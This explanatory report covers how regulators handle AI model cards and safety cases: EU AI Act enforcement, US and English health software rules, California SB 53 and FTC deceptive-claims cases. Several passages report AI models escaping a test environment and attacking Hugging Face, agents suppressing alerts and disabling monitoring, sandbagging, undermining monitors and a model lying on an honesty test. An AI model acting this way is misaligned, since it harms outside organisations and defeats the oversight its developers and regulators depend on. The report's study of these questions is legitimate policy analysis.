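The public document seems to fall short of the Code in two places. The first is harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run influence operations. Kodama and Chen list it among the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess, and the developer must define capability tiers for all four. OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The Code requires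 tiers even if that is true. The full Framework sent to the AI Office may contain them.

The second is the six-month update. Under the Code, a developer doesn't have to update the report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and access it has) have not changed. OpenAI's version of this exception requires only that the capabilities have not *materially* changed. A model that became more likely to deceive users, but no more capable, could therefore need an updated report under the Code but not under OpenAI's exception.

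OpenAI makes its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The AI Office can therefore question a named company and its board about a decision that staff in California may have made.

### What following the Code proves

A developer that follows the Code has evidence that it complies with the AI Act, but Samwald and colleagues state that this evidence is not conclusive. Under Articles 53 and 55, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, meaning a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Only compliance with such a standard creates a *presumption of conformity*, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question.

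If a developer followed a harmonised standard for adversarial testing, the Commission would have to presume that the tests were adequate, and anyone who disagreed would need to show why they weren't. If the developer followed the Code instead, it could offer its tests as evidence, but the Commission would not have to presume that they were adequate.

Commentators disagree about whether the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers a presumption of conformity. The American research centre CSET wrote that it does, but the law blog Technology's Legal Edge took the opposite view in *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act's two relevant articles support the blog's view, because they mention the presumption only in connection with harmonised standards.

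Signing still has practical advantages. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, consider the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they follow the Code. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

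OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that Meta had declined to sign.

A developer that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under the Act, and must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission expects the developer to report what it has done and explain why this is enough, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's. The developer can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

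Such a developer doesn't have to write a Model Report, because the Act doesn't mention one. It could submit a safety case instead, and a strong one would do much to show that the developer had assessed and mitigated systemic risks. The developer would still need the Annex XI documentation, a copyright policy and the other items that a safety case doesn't supply.

### How the AI Office can test the documents

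The AI Office can start by requesting information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. To be ready for these requests, signatories must track the key decisions in their risk assessments and keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release. They may wait to compile some of these records until the AI Office asks for them.

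If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. In the chatbot example, it could try attacks in other languages or check whether the monitor works against attacks that get past the model.

The Commission can also demand measures to reduce risk. In extreme cases, it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), the German trade publication etailment's summary of a Heise report.

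The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, ignoring a request for information, refusing access for an evaluation or failing to take corrective measures. It must first give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

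The Commission can also fine a developer that negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", even if the developer did not intend to deceive anyone. The chatbot's developer, for example, could be fined for telling the AI Office that its 1,000 attacks were representative when they were all single questions in English. A vague answer might also be risky, because it could be incomplete.

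How well the AI Office can use these powers depends partly on its staff. When the Code came out, the drafters of its safety chapter called for the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts now supports the AI Office and national authorities. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment.

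### The first requests

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August.

One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The other set covered safety and security, outside evaluation, and the monitoring of models after release. The Code requires signatories to address all of these subjects in their own documents.

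The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, about incidents in the summer of 2026 in which the companies' models broke into outside organisations during testing, according to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It reportedly did so after deciding that the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. The account doesn't identify those documents or what they lacked, so it is weak evidence about the standard the AI Office applies. It does suggest that the AI Office won't end an inquiry just because a company has voluntarily disclosed documents.

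Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports his argument, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use.

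The Code may give the AI Office a way around this problem. A near miss involving "a similar model" is one of the grounds for updating a Model Report. If an unreleased model escaped its test environment, the AI Office could ask the developer why it still considered a similar model already on the market acceptably safe. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, so they could not easily dismiss the question as irrelevant.

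### High-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers of these systems must prepare a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the file's contents, which begin much like a model card, with the system's intended purpose, its version and how it interacts with other hardware and software.

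The file supplies information for a *conformity assessment*, which determines whether the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. Providers can carry out many of these assessments themselves, but others need an outside organisation called a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 11* page shows that small companies may supply the information on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. A frontier model has no equivalent assessment before release, even though it may have far more users than a recruitment tool.

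The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A company building a recruitment tool on someone else's general-purpose model can use the time to prepare its file. Article 53 already requires the model's provider to give the company information about the model's capabilities and limitations.

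## How do health regulators use model cards alongside safety evidence?

Health regulators already handle both model cards and safety evidence, sometimes for the same product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before companies can sell them. A separate federal office sets rules for the electronic health records that hospitals use. In England, companies that make software for the National Health Service (NHS) must write a safety case for it.

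### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what a company should submit to sell a medical device that uses AI. Its appendices include an example model card and an example public summary that contains a model card. The card briefly describes the device for its users, but FDA reviewers expect much more information than the card provides.

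A company can bring some devices to market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older device need not use AI, but it must have the same intended use, and the new one must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. For other devices, the company must provide reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective. An accurate model card would not be enough to meet either requirement.

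The draft therefore has separate sections on risk assessment, data, model development, validation, monitoring after sale and cybersecurity. FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* reproduces a table showing where each item belongs. For example, the risk assessment goes in the risk management file, and information for users goes in the labelling.

Even the device description covers more than a typical model card. The FDA asks who will install, use and maintain the device, what training they need, and how much of the work it automates compared with current care. If a hospital can change a setting, such as the threshold for an alert, the company should explain how it chose the range of settings and how the device performs across that range.

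Machine-learning engineers often use "validation" for part of the process of tuning a model, but the FDA reserves the word for "objective evidence" that a device can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. A developer could therefore report its tuning results as validation without giving FDA reviewers any of the evidence they need.

Some of that evidence can come from records the company must already keep. The quality rules in force when the FDA wrote the draft required many manufacturers to test production units under real or simulated conditions of use and to review design changes before making them. Reviewers can also ask for more information, as offshore regulators can.

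The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, when the FDA's web page labelled it "not for implementation". The agency's device centre has put the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority group of planned guidance. The final version would not be binding either. A company can legally omit the model card, but it must still make the showing that the statute requires.

Under the FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can describe its intended changes to an AI device in advance. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. Similarly, an offshore operator can include expected changes in its safety case.

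### Safety cases for infusion pumps

The FDA had already recommended safety cases for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, including deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The agency traced many of the problems to poor design. In one software fault, known as key bounce, a pump registered a single keystroke as several, so it could deliver a much higher rate than the nurse had entered.

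In 2014, the FDA finalised guidance it had proposed in 2010, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*. The guidance recommended that manufacturers organise their submissions as a "safety assurance case" addressing hazards that range from electrical and software faults to user mistakes.

A pump's alarm may sound correctly on a test bench and still fail to bring a nurse, because the ward is noisy or the on-screen message is confusing. A safety case is useful here because the manufacturer has to explain how the software, electrical and usability tests together deal with that hazard. If the tests are only in separate reports, the reviewer has to work this out.

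In its AI draft, the FDA asks for much of the same evidence but does not call for a safety case. A manufacturer could still organise its submission as one, since the FDA accepts alternative approaches that meet the legal requirements. The FDA recommended safety cases for pumps after years of accident reports about a familiar machine, and it has no comparable record for most new AI devices.

### Source attributes in American health records

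The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. According to survey data in Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), 99% of hospitals had a certified system in 2024.

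An ONC rule known as HTI-1 in effect required a model card for these systems. From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to provide 31 facts about that tool, called source attributes. These include the tool's developer and funder, intended use, known risks, training data, validation, performance and plans for monitoring, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Most would fit under the headings that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for model cards in 2018.

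The intended readers were the people using the software. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that they had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!"

A company that sold health record software without predictive tools did not have to fill in the entries, according to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024). But ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* states that if the company supplied a tool as part of its certified product, it had to give users the information even when another company had built the tool. It therefore had a reason to get good documentation from that other company.

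According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the source attributes were meant to help users decide for themselves whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe. Developers could therefore meet this requirement by disclosing the attributes, without having to demonstrate that the tool had those qualities. HTI-1 separately required developers to apply risk management to predictive tools.

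ONC has now dropped the source attribute and risk management requirements, though it kept the criterion that contained them. The change is part of HTI-5, a rule that ONC proposed in December 2025 and published in final form on 28 October 2026. The final rule removes 14 of ONC's 60 certification criteria, compared with 34 in the proposal. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

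Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC justified the proposal by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. According to the National Law Review, ONC relied in the final rule on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the developers bore the cost of producing the information and so had an interest in the outcome. Clinicians on a ward may also be the wrong readers to count. A hospital committee deciding whether to use the tool might read all 31 entries, even though a nurse answering an alert at night won't open the list. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label, which most people don't read every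 time they eat.

According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians objected that they would have to do more vetting themselves without standard disclosures. They can still demand the same information in their contracts, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power than a large hospital group and may be less likely to get it. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

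HTI-5 also changes how developers show that they designed their software with safety in mind. They previously had to test it with users and report the results. Now they need only attest that they meet the requirement, which gives a hospital very little to examine.

### England's clinical safety cases

England's DCB0129 standard requires companies that make health software for the NHS to manage the risk their products pose to patients. Its legal basis is the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The requirements below come from the 2018 version, and manufacturers should check for a later one.

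The manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer, who has to be a registered clinician with suitable experience and knowledge of risk management. A doctor or nurse is more likely than an engineer to know what clinical staff will do while they wait four seconds for a screen to load.

The officer and the development team work out how the software could harm patients. They enter each possibility in a *hazard log*, along with its causes, its likely effect on a patient and the measures that control it. They estimate the severity and likelihood of harm before and after those measures, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They keep the log open for the life of the product, so a complaint from a hospital may lead them to add a hazard or change an estimate.

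The *clinical safety case report* presents the safety case for the software at one point in time, such as the release of a new version. A hazard log alone would not be enough, because marking a hazard "closed" does not show that the measures against it will work on a busy ward.

The manufacturer gives the report to the hospital, and no regulator has to accept it before the hospital uses the software. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital to have its own clinical safety officer and to assess the hazards of using the software with its own staff, equipment and procedures. The hospital can refuse to deploy the software if the manufacturer's safety case is poor.

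This arrangement gives the hospital a practical reason to question the safety case, but how well it can do so depends on its expertise. The safety officer works for the manufacturer whose product is under review, and DCB0129 does not provide for independent verifiers like those who examine offshore equipment. Software that is also a medical device must meet separate UK device rules.

### One sepsis alert, three sets of documents

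Suppose a company builds a program that reads patients' electronic records and alerts a nurse when an adult may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company tests it on the records of 10,000 patients, 200 of whom had sepsis. The program flags 170 of the 200, or 85%. It also flags 980 of the other 9,800 patients, so about one in seven of its 1,150 alerts is correct.

The model card should include these figures and the results for patients the program serves less well. If 20 of the 200 had weakened immune systems and the program caught 12 of them, the card should give both numbers as well as the 60%, because 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

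The FDA's reviewers would look in the submission for the study behind the figures. They would want to know where the records came from, whether any of the same patients were in the training data, and how doctors had established who had sepsis. They would also ask about the alert threshold. A higher threshold might halve the false alarms to 490 but miss 50 of the 200 sepsis patients instead of 30. The company would need to explain which settings it allows and why.

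None of this shows whether the program makes a ward safer. Suppose that without it, staff recognise sepsis in time in 160 of the 200 patients. If they keep watching as carefully as before and recognise 80% of the 30 cases the program misses, the total rises to 194. (It would probably be a little lower, since a case that is hard for the program may also be hard for a nurse.) If they stop looking and rely on the alerts, the total is 170. If they also ignore one correct alert in five because most alerts are false, it drops to 136, which is fewer than without the program, even though the model card was accurate.

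The clinical safety case has to address that possibility. The hazard log would include the risks that staff treat the absence of an alert as reassurance and that they learn to ignore alerts. The manufacturer might respond with training, a clearer display and an instruction to continue routine checks. HSE would regard most of these measures as weak because they rely on people's behaviour, so the manufacturer would need evidence from real wards that the measures work.

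| Fact | Model card | FDA submission | Clinical safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program is for adults | State it | Describe the users, setting and workflow | Argue that the software won't run on children's wards |
| It catches 170 of 200 cases | State it | Supply the validation study | Argue that ward checks will catch enough of the other 30 |
| It catches 12 of 20 patients with weakened immune systems | State it as a limitation | Supply results by patient group | Argue for extra checks, or exclude these patients |
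| Hospitals can change the alert threshold | State the default | Report performance across the permitted range | Argue that a hospital can't choose a dangerous setting unnoticed |
| Six in seven alerts are false | State it | Assess the risk to patients | Argue that nurses will still respond |

The division is less strict than the table suggests, because an FDA submission must also persuade its reader. The FDA's risk assessment and the English hazard log would probably share many entries. In an American hospital, the source attributes would have supplied the information in the table's first column until HTI-5 took effect. After that, the hospital would depend on its contract, the labelling and whatever the FDA makes public.

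### How much applies to general-purpose models

Health regulators can handle a general-purpose model once someone has turned it into a product with a particular purpose. Under HTI-1, large language models would probably have counted as predictive tools when a certified developer supplied them to support decisions, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI*. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which turn recorded consultations into clinical notes, NHS England similarly expects suppliers to comply with DCB0129 and organisations using the scribes to comply with DCB0160. A clinical safety officer can enter the risks that a scribe will leave out an allergy or invent a symptom in a hazard log.

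The English division of responsibility would also suit general-purpose models. The company that makes the scribe knows how doctors will use it, and the hospital knows its own wards, but neither can see how the underlying model was trained or when it will change. They need that information from the model's developer, and a model card is a sensible place for much of it. A change control plan like the FDA's could help with updates if the developer were willing to say in advance what it would change.

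The evidence is harder to transfer to general-purpose models. The FDA's idea of validation depends on a specific intended use, and a chatbot that answers questions about sepsis, tax and poetry doesn't have one. Its developer can measure how well it answers a set of medical questions, but no set of 10,000 records represents everything its users will ask. There is also no single existing practice to compare it with. The sepsis program has to improve on staff, who would have recognised 160 of the patients without it, but a general-purpose model replaces something different for each user, and sometimes nothing.

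The risk of deliberate misuse is also difficult to assess. A nurse who ignores an alert is trying to look after patients, and the manufacturer can study how often nurses do this and redesign the display. A hazard log can also include people seeking instructions for a chemical weapon, but a trial on a hospital ward doesn't help estimate how often they will succeed.

A model developer could still write a safety case for each of a few serious hazards, such as help with weapons, and leave the makers of medical products to argue that their own products are safe. The developer would have to give those companies enough information to make their arguments, and tell them when a new version of the model had made those arguments out of date.

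## What happens when a published safety document is wrong or misleading?

A hospital can rely on a model card only if the card is accurate. A developer that publishes a false or misleading safety document may break frontier AI law, consumer law or both. Even an accurate document can help the developer's opponent in a lawsuit.

### California's ban on false statements

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and followed their own frontier AI frameworks.

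The bans cover statements of any kind, so a developer could break the law in a blog post or a remark to a journalist as easily as in a system card. A true statement can also mislead, for instance if the chatbot's developer reported that 1,000 attacks on it had failed but left out that each was a single question in English.

Neither ban applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith, provided it was also reasonable under the circumstances. If the developer's safety team sincerely believed that the monitor blocked nine out of ten harmful answers, but had never tested it against attacks that beat the model, the claim would be honest but might still be unreasonable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exception among the concessions to the bill's opponents, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

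SB 53 does not define how to count violations, so a large developer that repeated one false sentence in five system cards might owe up to $1 million for one violation or up to $5 million for five.

Outsiders will rarely know enough to recognise a false statement. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. Their employer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. An engineer who knew that a promised test had never taken place could give the state information missing from the published document.

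### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release had violated SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The dispute concerns OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability. It was the first model OpenAI had released with that rating. The Midas Project says the rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI apparently released the model without them.

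OpenAI answered that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had already taken this position in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it conceded in a note that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards apply regardless of autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

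The system card contains evidence for both sides. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that it has no robust test of long-range autonomy. OpenAI also applied different standards to the two capabilities. It rated the model High on cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but on autonomy it relied on a lack of evidence that the model had the ability. The card also reports that a US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI could reply that working for hours in a tester's set-up is different from running a long operation alone, and that it disclosed all of this itself.

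The good-faith exception covers a reasonable but mistaken statement about compliance, but not a failure to comply. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI could have violated SB 53 by honestly misreading its own document. OpenAI could have reduced that risk by publishing clearer wording before the release, since SB 53 requires a developer to justify changes to its framework but not to get approval for them.

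A court would also have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was binding. OpenAI now presents a different document, its Frontier Governance Framework, as the one SB 53 requires. If the Preparedness Framework was only a voluntary policy, breaking it would not by itself violate the duty to follow a framework. But a misleading statement about it could still violate the first ban, which covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

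The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No court or agency had publicly ruled on the allegation by mid-November 2026.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

The argument resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that the founder of the Midas Project argued that the attacking model clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. But the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier.

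KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53's duty to report incidents did not cover the attack, partly because nobody was hurt. California sued anyway on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

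As part of its case, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during experimental testing, yet ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

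OpenAI relies on its publications too. Its spokesperson described the technical and independent reports since July as part of an "extensive and transparent effort", and objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The lawsuit is at an early stage. These are the two sides' positions, and the state still has to prove its allegations.

### The federal rule that claims need evidence

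The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its 1984 policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product before making the claim. How much evidence the company needs depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and what experts in the field consider adequate. A company that advertises test results must have results at least as strong as those it advertises.

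This is a kind of duty to demonstrate, but the company chooses what it must demonstrate. A developer doesn't have to advertise its chatbot as impossible to misuse, but if it did, it would need evidence for that claim. A record of 1,000 failed attacks would fall far short, because it is compatible with 30 successful attacks a month.

The FTC applied the rule in 2025 to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that the underlying model worked well only on academic writing and that independent testing on general text had found it 53% accurate, barely better than guessing. In a settlement that included no fine, Workado agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence and to keep the evidence it relied on.

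IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software, made claims closer to those in a model card. It advertised that its software had no racial or gender bias and had been trained on millions of faces. In a complaint announced in December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for its claim about bias and had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people, along with artificial variants of those images. IntelliVision also settled, so no trial tested the FTC's evidence in either case.

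It is less clear how the rule applies to a system card. A statement is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and a developer could argue that hardly any consumers read system cards. That argument would be weaker if the developer's sales pages repeated the card's figures, or if business customers used the card to choose between models.

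### Pieces Technologies and the error rate

States have similar consumer laws. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software used generative AI to summarise patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving it patient data. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement that the AI made up.

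The Attorney General alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing, said its figure was accurate, and paid no fine.

By the earlier formula, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independently checked summaries without a single severe hallucination to get the 95% upper bound down to one in 100,000. The result would also depend on the definition of "severe" and on whether the checkers could spot a plausible invention in a long medical record.

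Under the settlement, Pieces must explain what any such measure in its marketing means and how the company calculated it. It must also tell customers about the product's training data, intended use, known limitations and possible misuses. Texas had objected to an unsupported number, and much of the remedy was to disclose the kind of information a model card contains.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI laboratories

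An FTC spokesperson confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The FTC did not say at the time whether it had found any violation.

Two weeks later, *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the agency confirmed it. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* relays an unnamed source's account that the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing materials, and plans to seek testimony from top executives. The FTC could compare the marketing with the internal documents to check whether each company had evidence for its safety claims when it made them.

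### Safety documents as evidence in court

American courts generally exclude *hearsay*, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof that it is true. The rule does not stop one side from using the other side's own statements. If a developer wrote in a system card that it had no robust test of autonomy, a claimant could use the sentence to prove that it had none. But to prove the card's favorable claims, the developer would usually need the underlying records or a witness, and the claimant could challenge both.

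A document can also prove what its author knew, and liability for negligence depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that high cyber capability could remove a key obstacle to a model sabotaging research or escaping. California makes this kind of argument in its lawsuit against OpenAI. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the Attorney General noted that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

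The same passage may help the company show that it took reasonable care, because a developer that looked for a danger and published what it found has at least taken the danger seriously. The table applies this to three statements in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, using hypothetical arguments.

| Statement in the card | A claimant could argue | OpenAI could argue |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of internal use happens after the event and cannot prevent harm | OpenAI knew of the gap and kept using the model | It disclosed the gap and was working to close it |
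| OpenAI has no robust test of long-range autonomy | It had no sound basis for treating the model as lacking autonomy | It used the best substitutes it had and admitted their limits |
| Unknown universal jailbreaks (methods that work on many requests) will be hard to find | The UK AI Security Institute found one in about ten hours | It published the Institute's result in the same card |

Promises in a published safety document carry more legal risk than descriptions, because a company that breaks its own safety policy has usually given claimants evidence of negligence. That evidence is not conclusive, since the company may have set itself a higher standard than the law requires.

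Courts generally do not let a claimant use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent earlier, because allowing this would discourage repairs. Many courts do not apply this rule to a report that investigates what caused an accident. The safeguards that OpenAI strengthened after July may therefore be harder to use against it than the reports it published about the attack.

### Why following the rules is only a partial defence

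A developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still lose a negligence case. In most American courts, compliance with a safety statute is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof, because a statute usually sets a minimum and may not address the danger that caused the harm. The California legislature removed most doubt that this rule applies to SB 53 by making the law's duties add to those under other laws and leaving existing rights and remedies intact.

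Compliance can help a defendant much more when a regulator has examined the product's safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to an older device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked most state-law claims over a catheter that the FDA had approved after reviewing evidence of its safety and effectiveness. Federal law expressly overrides some state requirements when federal requirements apply to a device, and the Court found that the full review imposed such federal requirements but the equivalence review did not.

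No such federal law protects frontier developers. Under disclosure laws, a developer doesn't have to persuade a regulator before release, but it also has no approval to show a court afterwards.

### Whether liability makes reports vaguer

Binding frameworks may encourage companies to make weak promises. Consumer law also gives companies some reason to be vague, because courts tend to treat a boast such as "industry-leading safety" as sales talk that nobody could prove false, while an Attorney General can test a specific claim such as "fewer than one severe error in 100,000".

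There is some evidence that developers respond in this way. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher describes how Anthropic published a separate framework just before SB 53 took effect instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. She calls the new document significantly thinner and says it sets out risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The timing fits the objection but does not by itself establish Anthropic's motive, and the Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules.

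Precise commitments can also distort the measurements behind a report. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

In another of her examples, xAI adopted a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. Outsiders could object only because xAI had published a numerical limit in its policy.

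A vague safety document gives a developer less legal protection than it seems to. In a lawsuit, the claimant can usually obtain internal test results and emails. A jury that sees a precise internal warning next to a bland public report may conclude that the company hid the danger. Leaving out an important fact can be deceptive, and in the EU an incomplete answer to the AI Office can lead to a fine. If a careful developer publishes its methods, bad results and doubts, its internal records are much less likely to hurt its case. It has also warned its customers, and it can more easily show that its statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

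That argument is persuasive for test results and known limitations, but weaker for promises and for conclusions such as "the remaining risk is acceptable", which the developer can often omit without misleading anyone. Those promises and conclusions distinguish a safety case from a model card, so fear of liability probably gives developers a reason to publish only a model card unless a law requires more.

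## Would the risk reports and safety cases that AI developers write satisfy a regulator?

Some frontier developers have voluntarily committed to safety cases, and OpenAI has published guidelines for writing them. A document that followed those guidelines would give a regulator like the one that supervises North Sea platforms far more to assess than a system card would. The regulator would probably still send the document back and ask how much risk the company is willing to accept and how it knows that its list of hazards is complete.

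### From research papers to company policies

Two groups of researchers, led by Clymer and by Buhl, brought safety cases into frontier AI in 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, took up the subject the same year. Feakins and colleagues explain that the institute's researchers have since written templates that build on the work of Clymer's group, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

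Inability arguments stop working once a model is capable enough. In 2024 Anthropic described a hypothetical model whose developer could no longer rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately underperform on tests or undermine monitoring. Low test scores would prove little about such a model, so the developer would need another argument.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies, but a regulator assessing a particular model would need the safety case for that model. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports. If a Risk Report showed only that a model had stayed below the company's thresholds, a regulator would still need to know why those thresholds were low enough. Buhl and colleagues expect a safety case to explain this.

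### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

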